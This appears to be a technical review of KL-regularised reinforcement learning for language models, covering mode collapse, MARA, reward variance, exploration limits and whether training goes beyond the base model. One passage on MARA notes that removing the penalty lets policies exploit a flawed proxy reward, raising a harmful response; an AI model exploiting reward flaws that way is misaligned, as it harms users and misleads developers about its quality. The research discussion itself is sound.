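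When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. B and C have equal rewards in the running example, so lowering β never raises C's probability relative to B's. If all three responses have the same low reward, the optimal policy is the reference model.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132, and in the trained policy the more likely of the two did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

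The formula gives more reason to blame the loss of variety on small reward differences than on equal rewards. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves any imbalance the reference model already had. If the reference model had produced B and C equally often, they would have remained equally common after training.

### Why a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety

Some researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. When the target distribution has several peaks, minimising reverse KL tends to select one of them, while minimising forward KL tends to cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this explanation for reasoning models.

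Reverse KL tends to favour one peak of the target when the distribution being fitted is too simple to match it. A single bell curve can't fit two peaks, so it covers one under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible distribution can match both peaks under either divergence.

Adding a forward KL penalty to a reward also differs from minimising forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. A small increase in π(y) changes the penalised objective at a rate of r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y), whereas it reduces the forward KL to a fixed target h at a rate of h(y)/π(y). For the two to match, h would have to contain the term r(y)π(y), so it would change whenever the policy did.

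The optimum under a forward KL penalty also keeps the reference model's ratio between responses with equal rewards. At β = 0.1 in the running example, two samples from this optimum differ 18% of the time, compared with 2% under reverse KL. But nearly all of the variety under forward KL comes from A, which is worthless.

Some evidence favours forward KL. In the experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a reverse KL objective led to a single style of solution, while a forward KL objective led to several. The paper describes the forward KL term as making the model rehearse what it already knew. The result fits the theory if the original model used several methods reasonably often, because forward KL heavily penalises abandoning any of them. However, forward KL gives a rare method no advantage over a common one that earns the same reward.

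### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works backwards from the ratio formula. Two responses y and z are equally likely at the optimum when

r(y) − r(z) = β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

MARA changes the rewards so that this holds for every good response. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch, the code picks the good response with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z, and gives every good response y the reward

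r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. For a good response y, multiplying π_ref(y) by exp(new reward/β) gives π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for all good responses.

With a threshold of 1 in the running example, B is the anchor. C's reward rises from 1 to 3.30 when β = 0.5, and to 1.46 when β = 0.1.

| | Reference | Usual optimum, β = 0.5 | Usual optimum, β = 0.1 | MARA, β = 0.5 | MARA, β = 0.1 |
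|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.549 | 0.0004 | 0.381 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.446 | 0.990 | 0.310 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.010 | 0.310 | 0.500 |
| Chance that two samples differ | 18% | 50% | 2% | 66% | 50% |

Ordinary training can increase variety at first, as it does here at β = 0.5, because B catches up with A before replacing it.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less predictable, is a less targeted alternative. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with coefficient η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η) and divides the rewards by β + η instead of β. With η = β, B is about 10 times as likely as C instead of 99 times. But the bonus flattens the whole distribution, so a gibberish string with a reference probability of 10^−30 gets a weight of 10^−15.

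MARA leaves low-scoring gibberish alone, but it removes the penalty's protection against rare responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In the earlier example, C was harmful, with a true reward of −3 and a proxy reward of 3. At β = 1, MARA would raise C's probability from 0.017 to 0.19 and lower the average true reward from 0.18 to −0.37. *SAGE* also argues that the KL penalty concentrates training on methods the model already favours, but it keeps the penalty because removing it can let models exploit flaws in the reward. It instead adjusts the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty while reasoning.

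MARA also equalises the probabilities of exact texts rather than ideas. If one good idea has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has only one, MARA's optimal policy expresses the first idea a thousand times as often.

### How well MARA works

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one number, across a range of β values and random seeds. With MARA, many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often while still using the right format.

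They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real chat prompts and tested it on prompts that invite varied answers. They scored the answers with a different reward model from the one used in training, and estimated how many distinct kinds of answer appeared in ten samples. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds.

| Training | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer |
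|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Here MARA modified RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. MARA with forward KL did best on both measures, but ordinary training had barely reduced the number of kinds, so there was little collapse to repair. Every trained model scored below the untrained one on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, and MARA did no better than the other methods.

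The gains were also modest in drug design, where the model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. With 10,000 scored molecules per run, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules above the lower reward threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. MARA's molecules fell into slightly fewer structural groups (59 compared with 67). On a harder version with a higher threshold, MARA found 1,235 molecules and REINVENT found 1,098. With a different weight on the reward, REINVENT found more than MARA (1,488 compared with 1,404).

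### Non-zero probability is not variety

Some papers conclude that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. They argue that the penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps a non-zero probability. *ProteinZero* (2025), on protein generation, proves that a KL penalty rules out a policy that always gives the same output.

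A policy that always gives one response cannot maximise the KL-regularised objective. Moving a small probability ε to another response lowers the average reward by at most ε times the reward gap. It also lowers the KL penalty, which has weight β, by about βε log(1/ε), apart from terms proportional to ε. Since log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, a small enough shift always improves the objective.

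The theorem rules out a probability of exactly zero, but it puts no useful lower limit on variety. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy gives the worse one a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, so it will practically never be sampled.

The penalty does make a difference when several responses are equally good. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a policy that chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough updates, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and GRPO eventually put all probability on a single option. An option that happens to be sampled more often becomes more likely, and nothing pushes the policy back. A KL penalty pushes it back towards the reference model's ratios, but only weakly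 when β is small, because the push is proportional to β.

### When the penalty preserves useful variety

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a result about what the KL penalty preserves in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a network of states. In Blocksworld, for example, each state is an arrangement of blocks, and each step moves one block. The model receives a start state and a goal state, and earns a reward of 1 for a valid path. The theory assumes that the model's choice of next state depends only on the current state and the goal.

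Without a KL penalty, each policy-gradient update in effect trains the policy to imitate the correct paths it has just sampled. The chance of a wrong path on the training problems tends to zero, but the variety of correct paths keeps shrinking even after accuracy reaches 100%. A KL penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat. The penalty helps on new problems only if the base model is already capable.

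The formula for the optimal policy shows why the base model matters. If a fraction p of the reference model's responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the optimal policy is correct with probability

p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

The same KL penalty limits accuracy much more when the reference model is weak than when it is strong. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is right 98.5% of the time if the reference model is right 90% of the time, but only 45% if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 7% if it is right 1% of the time.

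Wang and colleagues tested their theory on a one-layer Transformer, using a random network of 100 states as well as Blocksworld. They also showed that Q-learning, which learns the value of each step, can keep its outputs varied at full training accuracy if it receives feedback on individual steps. Language-model developers rarely use Q-learning.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with β from 0.001 to 0.3. It compared the KL penalty with replay, which retrains the policy on its earlier correct solutions. On the PantryPlan task, where the initial model's diversity score was already 0.91, the model trained with a β of 0.3 scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. The model trained with replay scored 0.56 and solved 79.7%. On the MathIR task, the same β kept diversity higher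 than replay did (0.10 against 0.04), but the model solved only 20.7% of problems, compared with 81.6% with replay.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

The network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this problem for rewards of 0 or 1. As the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A perfect optimiser would therefore preserve the reference model's variety among correct answers.

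A language model that generates one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct answer. Matching the filtered model, which produces every correct answer in the right proportion, is much harder because the language model must coordinate its choices at every token. Dymetman compares two policies by their difference in accuracy minus β times their difference in KL. At β = 0.001, a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy outweighs almost 10 nats of extra KL. So if the network can't match the filtered model, a small β favours a policy that repeats a few reliably correct answers.

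Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's probabilities for the last token depend only on the middle token, not the first. After training at β = 0.2, the policy put a total of 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

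The policy's limited memory accounts for only part of this collapse. For the policy to be right every time, the middle token must determine the first, so it can produce at most three different sequences. But it can produce these, for example 000, 111 and 222, in any proportions. Spreading its probability over them in the reference model's proportions gives a lower KL than repeating 000, with the same accuracy. So when training at small β produces a policy that repeats 000, it has stopped short of the highest objective value that a policy with this limited memory can reach.

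Dymetman points out that policies with the same limitation can come much closer to the filtered model, for example if they are trained to minimise the forward KL from it. But only 39% of the forward-KL policy's varied answers were correct.

### When common answers get larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to maximising the average reward itself. They consider a policy that chooses among outcomes using logits and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j,

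d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the larger push. If the policy in the running example starts as the reference model and trains without a penalty, B starts out 99 times as likely as C and is nearly 3,000 times as likely by the time A's probability has fallen to 1%.

The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe is real, but it comes from the update rule as well as the objective. They go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. The natural policy gradient measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. It changes the log-ratio at a rate of r_i − r_j, so equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged. With a KL penalty, exact gradient ascent settles only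 at the optimal regularised policy, where B is again 99 times as likely as C.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The logit of outcome i then changes at a rate of

r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k,

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example, this gives B and C half each. The code must treat the probability in the denominator as a fixed number. If it differentiated that too, there would be nothing to learn, because the average of r/p is the sum of all the rewards, whatever the policy.

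This method needs a reward with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every reward in the example would change the result to 20% A, 40% B and 40% C. Human comparisons don't determine this constant, so the method works better with rewards from checked answers than with those from a typical RLHF reward model. It also needs outcomes that code can count. Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples, and set a minimum for that estimate to avoid very large rewards.

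The method was tested using GRPO with a KL penalty on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid answers. The figures are the percentages of valid answers that the trained policies found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tests are too different to compare the two methods. The results on causal graphs also depended on the group size. With the same minimum probability, the policy found 44% of valid answers with groups of 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

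In a small grid experiment, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but later reached the outcome with 35 paths almost every time. With a bonus for the entropy of whole paths, the optimal policy would take all 42 paths equally often and reach that outcome 83% of the time. The trained policy was well above that rate, so the optimum alone doesn't explain the collapse. Inverse probability scaling kept the two outcomes at similar frequencies.

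### How to tell the causes apart

The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 suggests that training dynamics matter. Both numbers earned the same reward, so by the ratio formula the policy should keep the base model's proportions, even if these were uneven. Instead, nearly every run produced only one number. In most runs the number was 1, which the base model preferred, but in at least one it was 2. A perfect optimiser would never reverse the base model's preference when the rewards are equal.

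A more direct test would start the policy with different preferences from the reference model. Suppose the reference model prefers B to C by 99 to 1, but the policy starts out preferring C to B by the same margin. Training should restore the preference for B if the optimum determines the result, but C should stay ahead for a long time, especially at small β, if larger updates for common answers determine it. Repeating the runs with different random seeds and larger batches would show how much chance matters, because larger batches should make the winner more predictable.

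Researchers could also combine runs that have collapsed in different ways, for example by choosing at random, for each prompt, between a policy that always answers 1 and one that always answers 2. The mixture is just as accurate. Because KL divergence is convex, the right mixture also diverges less from the reference model than either policy alone, so it scores higher on the objective. If one network can learn to imitate the mixture, neither the objective nor the network's capacity explains the collapse, and the training process is at fault. If no network of that size can imitate it, Dymetman's explanation becomes more likely.

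## Why can training stay near the reference while rewards remain low?

Training can also fail by hardly changing the policy, so that the KL divergence stays small and the reward barely rises. The KL penalty may outweigh the reward gained from better responses, or the reward may barely distinguish between the responses that the policy produces. The reference model may give good responses very low probability, so that correcting it incurs a large penalty. Or the policy may never sample a better response. Lowering β weakens the penalty, but it doesn't make the reward more informative or help the policy find responses it never samples.

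### What a rare response costs

A policy that always gives response y incurs a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 6.9β for response C in the running example. C has a reward of 1, and the untrained reference model scores 0.10 on the objective, so always answering C scores higher than the reference model only if β is below 0.9/6.9, or about 0.13. Even then, always answering B scores higher than always answering C, because B has the same reward and a penalty of only 2.3β.

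Suppose instead that C is twice as good as B, with a reward of 2. Always answering C then beats always answering B if β is below 1/(6.9 − 2.3), or about 0.22. The exact optimum mixes the responses:

| β | Penalty for always answering C | Optimal probability of C | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.91 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.59 | 1.56 | 4.18 |
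| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.996 | 2.00 | 6.86 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy stays within 0.08 nats of the reference model and gets a reward of 0.24 out of a possible 2. Longer training can't raise the reward, because the policy already maximises its objective.

The KL penalty adds up over a long response. Suppose a correct proof needs five unusual steps, and the reference model takes each of them once in 100 attempts. A policy that always gives that proof has a KL divergence of about 23 nats from the reference. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the reward exceeds the penalty only when β is below about 0.043. At β = 0.001, the value used for DeepSeek-R1, the penalty is only 0.023. These figures are approximate under GRPO, which rescales rewards, but if a run with such a small β stays near its reference model, the cause is probably something other than the KL penalty.

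### Stability without improvement

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested β from 0.001 to 1 on mathematics problems. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The policy kept improving on its training problems, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference model.

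With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall in accuracy. With β at 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. When the penalty was on divergence from the original base model instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

A rough calculation suggests why the change came between β = 0.1 and β = 1. If a policy solves a problem half the time, GRPO-style rescaling gives a correct response an advantage of 1. With k2 as the loss, the penalty opposes increases in a token's probability with strength β log(π/π_ref). This cancels an advantage of 1 when the token is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model if β = 1, but only when it is 22,000 times as likely if β = 0.1. With k3, which was used for the main results, the strength never exceeds β, so at β = 0.1 the penalty can't cancel an advantage of 1 however likely the token becomes.

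Huang and colleagues attribute the late collapse to reverse KL, which can stay low even when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's solutions. In their measurements, a larger β reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less. This explanation doesn't fit k3 well, because k3 used as a loss penalises forward KL. A simpler explanation is that both estimators use only text sampled from the policy. Once the policy has almost stopped producing a solution, the batches rarely contain it, so the penalty is unlikely to restore it.

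Their remedy supplies the missing text. ARMOR adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of samples, and it optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference model, απ + (1 − α)π_ref. The mixture also loosens PPO-style clipping for tokens that the reference model favours. With a margin ε, the upper limit on a token's new probability becomes

(1 + ε)π_old + ε((1 − α)/α)π_ref.

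For ε = 0.2, α = 0.8, π_old = 0.01 and π_ref = 0.2, the limit rises from 0.012 to 0.022.

Continuing training with ARMOR raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 15.2% to 18.1% for the Qwen2.5 model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. (The team used the 2024 competition to select checkpoints, so the 2025 scores are a fairer test.) The Qwen2.5 model could therefore still have improved when the strong penalty kept it close to the reference model. The reference responses alone stabilised training but led to lower accuracy. With the mixture alone, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed.

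### When the reward hardly varies

A policy can also stand still because the reward gives it almost no direction. If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of y is

π(y)(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The squared length of this gradient is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)², which can't exceed the variance of the reward under the policy, Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)². If the policy's usual responses all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero. The KL term doesn't help at the start, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

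Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a limit on the speed of training. They consider rewards between −1 and 1 and policy-gradient training with very small steps, and measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For β up to 10.5, their bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by γ simplifies to

t ≥ (1 − exp(−γ/9)) / (8 L² G² V^(1/3)).

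V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum response length, and G limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the model's parameters. The proof shows that when V is small, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't suddenly grow. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. β does not appear in the bound, so removing an ordinary KL penalty doesn't relax it.

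A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still cause this problem. Suppose people value A, B and C at 0, 0.99 and 1. One reward model gives those scores, while another gives 0, 0.01 and 1. Both rank every pair correctly and use the same range. But the reference model rarely produces C, so the reward variance is 0.088 with the first reward model and 0.001 with the second. The minimum time in the bound is 4.4 times as long with the second, and the initial push towards B is 111 times weaker.

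GRPO would largely fix this case, because its rescaling magnifies the small gap between A and B. It can't help if all the rewards in a group are equal. If only C earned a reward, 99.2% of groups of eight responses would contain no C, and every advantage in those groups would be zero.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on general instructions, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking.

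| Reward used in training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation of 0.94. Both correlations come from only six models, one of which the team designed to have low variance.

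A reward with high variance can still be inaccurate. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train policies of about 3 billion parameters or fewer. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so developers need to measure variance on responses from the policy they are training.

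### A reference model that is sure of the wrong answer

Research on robot control identified another way for a reference policy to obstruct learning. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots that learn from a few expert demonstrations and then practise with a KL penalty. Their reference policy is a neural network that predicts a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the robot's policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference is

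log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 nats when σ₀ is also 0.1, 97 nats when σ₀ is 0.01 and about 10,000 nats when σ₀ is 0.001. At an action a, the gradient of the reference's log-density has size |a − μ₀|/σ₀², so it grows a hundredfold each time σ₀ shrinks tenfold. If σ₀ is small enough, this term outweighs the reward.

The reference policy's variance fell towards zero away from the demonstrations, so the penalty pulled the robot hardest towards that policy where there was least evidence that its actions were good. A lower limit on the variance stops the divergence from exploding, but Rudner and colleagues argue it still leaves a poor learning signal. They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases away from the data, and obtained much better results on simulated walking and hand-manipulation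 tasks.

The exploding gradient mostly doesn't carry over to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens and the KL penalty for a token grows with the logarithm of its rarity rather than with 1/σ₀². If a token's reference probability falls from one in 100 to one in a million, the KL divergence from always choosing it triples, from 4.6 to 13.8 nats. But the underlying problem can still occur, because a fine-tuned reference model may be confidently wrong on prompts unlike its training examples. The KL penalty is then largest for the corrections that matter most. Always choosing twenty such one-in-a-million tokens would add 276 nats, a penalty of 5.5 units of reward at β = 0.02. Making the reference model less certain reduces this penalty, but it also reduces the penalty for gibberish.

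### Waiting for a response that never appears

A good response can incur only a small KL penalty and be clearly rewarded, yet play no part in training because the policy never produces it. Most RLHF relies on passive exploration, in which new responses come only from the policy's random sampling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that passive exploration can fail to find good responses for a very long time.

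They analyse online DPO, which in each round adds one labelled comparison between two of the current policy's responses and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Their example has just two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a mediocre one with a reward of ½. For β below 0.087, they give the good response a reference probability of

ε = exp(−1/(8β)).

The argument then runs as follows:

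1. With probability (1 − ε)², both samples in a round are the mediocre response. The comparison is between two identical texts, so the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy.
2. Such a comparison favours no policy over any other. The proof resolves the tie by keeping the reference model. Gradient descent would do the same, since the gradient of the loss is zero.
3. Over 1/(2ε) rounds, the chance that the good response never appears is about 37%.
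4. Always giving the good response would raise the average reward by (1 − ε)/2 and cost β log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8. The reference model is therefore at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the objective.

Online DPO can thus remain at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The actual shortfall is about 0.37 in both cases because ε is tiny.

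The waiting time in these figures grows as β shrinks only because Xie and colleagues choose a worse reference model for each smaller β, which keeps the KL penalty for the good response at 1/8. If the reference model stays the same and produces the good response once in 518 attempts, as in the example at β = 0.02, the wait is about 259 rounds whatever the value of β. The result also applies to DPO on a fixed dataset drawn from the reference model.

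### When comparisons can't tell good from better

Finding a good response may not be enough if the comparisons provide little information about how good it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of 5 beats one with a reward of 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and a response with a reward of 6 beats it in 99.8%. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons for each of the better responses. If the gaps were 10 and 11 points instead of 5 and 6, it would take about 300,000 each. When the two better responses are compared directly, the one with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and fewer than 20 comparisons are enough.

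This effect explains why guarantees for online RLHF weaken quickly as the range of rewards, R_max, grows. The error bound of Xie and colleagues contains a factor of exp(2R_max), which is about 485 million when R_max is 10. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this factor to the flat ends of the sigmoid. An error in a predicted win rate is converted into an error in reward by dividing by the sigmoid's slope, which shrinks roughly as exp(−reward gap).

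Their solution, SE-POPO, keeps improving the opponent. In each stage of training, a fixed sampler supplies the second response in every comparison. At the end of the stage, the newly trained policy becomes the sampler for the next one. For a response whose reward exceeds its opponent's by no more than 1, Chen and colleagues prove that

shortfall in reward ≤ 20 R_max × shortfall in win rate,

where both shortfalls are relative to the best response. The exponential factor disappears, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with R_max. SE-POPO also adds an exploration bonus based on win rates. It did better than methods with and without such bonuses in the team's experiments. The exponential cost comes from learning through comparisons, so weakening the KL penalty wouldn't remove it.

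### Is the penalty to blame?

If the KL penalty were the main obstacle to finding new solutions, models trained without one should solve problems that their base models can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using pass@k.

Comparing pass@k at small and large k separates how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful for a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the problems that the base model could.

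This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them at larger k. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it solved.

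Yue and colleagues removed the KL term when they compared six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. Every trained policy's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, and the algorithms differed little. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. Runs without a KL penalty therefore explore poorly too.

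Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't help either. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because a penalty should help to preserve the reference model's range of solutions. The penalty on rare responses can't easily explain the drop in pass@128, since a solution with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model loses only 0.014 units of reward. The experiment tested only one coefficient, so it is weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

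Removing the penalty can even make a rare response harder to find. Suppose the policy in the running example has a separate logit for each response, trains without a penalty and happens to sample only A and B. By the time B is 99 times as likely as A, the probability of C has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0003, even though training has produced no evidence that C is bad.

*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the probability that the model gives to the prompts. On six mathematics tests, accuracy averaged over sampling temperatures was 33.6%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Pass@32 was 61.1%, compared with 57.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the penalty, because the method also gives more weight to prompts with higher probability under the reference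 model, which could account for some of the gain. The new penalty may also still restrain the responses indirectly, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of prompts and responses.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

*Sharpening* usually means training that makes a model more reliable at what it could already do without widening the range of problems it can solve. The difference between sharpening and learning something new is partly one of degree, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. A solution that the base model produces once in a billion attempts is new for practical purposes, even though training has only made it more likely.

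Some recent tests support the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling before training, the model solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64. It calls the result decisive, but the test had only 30 problems, so a single problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points.

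The base model's probabilities determine what the policy can find. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning base models to make a target text more or less likely before reinforcement learning. This change strongly affected whether reinforcement learning succeeded.

Still, training on easier problems can teach a policy methods that also work on harder ones, so it doesn't have to find every hard solution by luck from its starting point. If the base model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, 80 samples have less than a 0.1% chance of including a solution. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to one in 100, 80 new samples have a 55% chance. Long training could therefore gradually expand the range of problems a model can solve, provided the KL penalty doesn't stop it first.

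ProRL, a 2025 project, argues that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later extended to cover ProRL), ordinary training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically resets both the reference model and the optimiser. The resets reduce the KL penalty for moving further, but they don't make the policy sample anything unusual, so any expansion must also come from the longer training and the problems it uses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

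In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that sharpening occurs when supervised fine-tuning has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, leaving reinforcement learning little to discover. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in their mathematics experiments, which started from base models, although the pretraining data may have included similar solutions. The two papers also used different tests, so their results may not conflict, since pass@32 can rise even if the base model would overtake the trained one at k = 256.

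ARMOR's results suggest the same conclusion but have a similar limit. Its continued training raised average pass@16 on three mathematics competitions by 1.8 points for the Qwen2.5 model and 1.6 for the Qwen3 model, both over an already trained checkpoint. Gains at small k are encouraging, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that even multi-attempt scores can't prove that a model has discovered a strategy outside its base model's distribution.

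The evidence suggests that short training on small open models usually results in sharpening, but it doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve in general. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* similarly concludes that sustained training can add modest reasoning gains when the model has room to improve.

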